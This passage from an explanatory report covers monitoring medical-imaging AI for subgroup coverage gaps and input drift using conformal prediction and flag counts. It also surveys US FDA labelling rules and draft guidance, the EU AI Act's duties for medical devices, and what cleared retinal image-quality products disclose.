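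Several studies suggest that this happens. Older people, for example, have more ungradable eye photographs, are more likely to move during brain MRI and get higher scores from reconstruction detectors. But these studies measured image faults or detector scores, not what happens to patients whose images are flagged.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because it guarantees coverage only on average over all patients. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee the same coverage within each subgroup. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of AI for brain imaging, recommends calibrating each group separately, because good overall coverage can hide poor coverage of a minority.

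Separate thresholds need enough images from each group. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the conformal method needs at least 19 familiar images per group, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest of their scores. Groups should not always have equal flag rates. If the model really makes more errors in one group, more of that group's images should be flagged until the developers improve the model. A hospital should therefore compare both false flags and missed errors across groups.

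### Monitoring the whole stream of images

Some changes are too small to detect in any single image. Suppose an ageing X-ray tube raises the average detector score by a fifth of a standard deviation. A single image scoring that far above average is ordinary. But the average of 400 images normally varies by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a rise four times that size is very unlikely to be chance.

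Counting flags can also help detect changes in a clinic's images. The detector in the first example should flag about 67 images in every 1,000, give or take 16. If it flags 100, something has probably changed, such as the scanner, the patients or how staff position them.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how large such a signal can be, though in kidney disease prediction rather than imaging. The researchers calibrated conformal prediction on one set of patients, with a target coverage of 90%. On patients from a different population, coverage was only 22% to 25%. The failure would have been hard to notice without the correct diagnoses. One model gave each patient in the new population a single, confident-looking answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

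Measuring coverage requires the correct diagnoses, which may take months to arrive. Tests that only compare incoming data with old data are faster but less informative. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, which also used data tables instead of images, applied two such tests to several prediction tasks. Both detected a shift in every task, yet coverage after the shift ranged from 12% to 100%. Such an alarm is a reason for experts to check a random sample of recent cases, but does not by itself justify switching the model off.

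### US rules and guidance

The binding US rules mostly require manufacturers to tell users about limits on input. For triage software, the eCFR requires labelling that lists compatible scanners, imaging protocols and input image requirements, and describes situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. A rule added in June 2026 covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans and that the manufacturer may update under a plan agreed in advance. The labelling for this software must also include a version history and explain how users will learn of changes.

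The rule for retinal diagnostic software in *Title 21* of the eCFR goes further on image quality. Manufacturers must provide a training programme on taking good photographs and test whether it works. They must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras, and warn about factors that spoil images. Neither this rule nor the two for radiology software explicitly requires the software to reject unsuitable images itself.

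*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a broader, nonbinding draft guidance from the FDA, recommends that manufacturers describe the model's inputs, compatible devices and known limitations. If users can change an alert threshold, manufacturers should explain who may do so and how users can tell which setting is active. The draft also recommends monitoring products after sale for shifts in input data, missing values and changes in the patient population.

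The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for products that use the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require one for new types of device or those in the highest risk class. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. That month, the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

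### EU rules

The EU's AI Act contains more direct duties, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in medical devices remains in the high-risk category, but the Act's obligations for it now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Commission may also limit requirements that duplicate existing medical device law, which already obliges manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

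Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe circumstances that can reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, to specify the input data. Article 14 requires a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and that lets them disregard its output. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system in use and, as far as they control the input data, to make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that sends lateral films to a model built for frontal ones would probably fail to meet the requirement on input data.

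### What cleared products disclose

Public FDA records can show what a product's quality check covers. *K200422* (2020) is the record for IQA, a program by VisionQuest Biomedical that labels retinal photographs "Adequate" or "Inadequate". The program accepts JPEG images from four named camera models and checks them for crescents, shadows and blur, comparing each with a preset threshold. A clinic can tell from the record that the program was not designed to detect a photograph of the wrong part of the retina or an unfamiliar disease.

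Besides a list of faults, a clinic choosing a product needs to know what share of images the product rejects, how many of those a specialist could have read, and how many unreadable images it accepts. For retinal products, the most useful figures come from independent tests such as those in Denmark, Germany and England.
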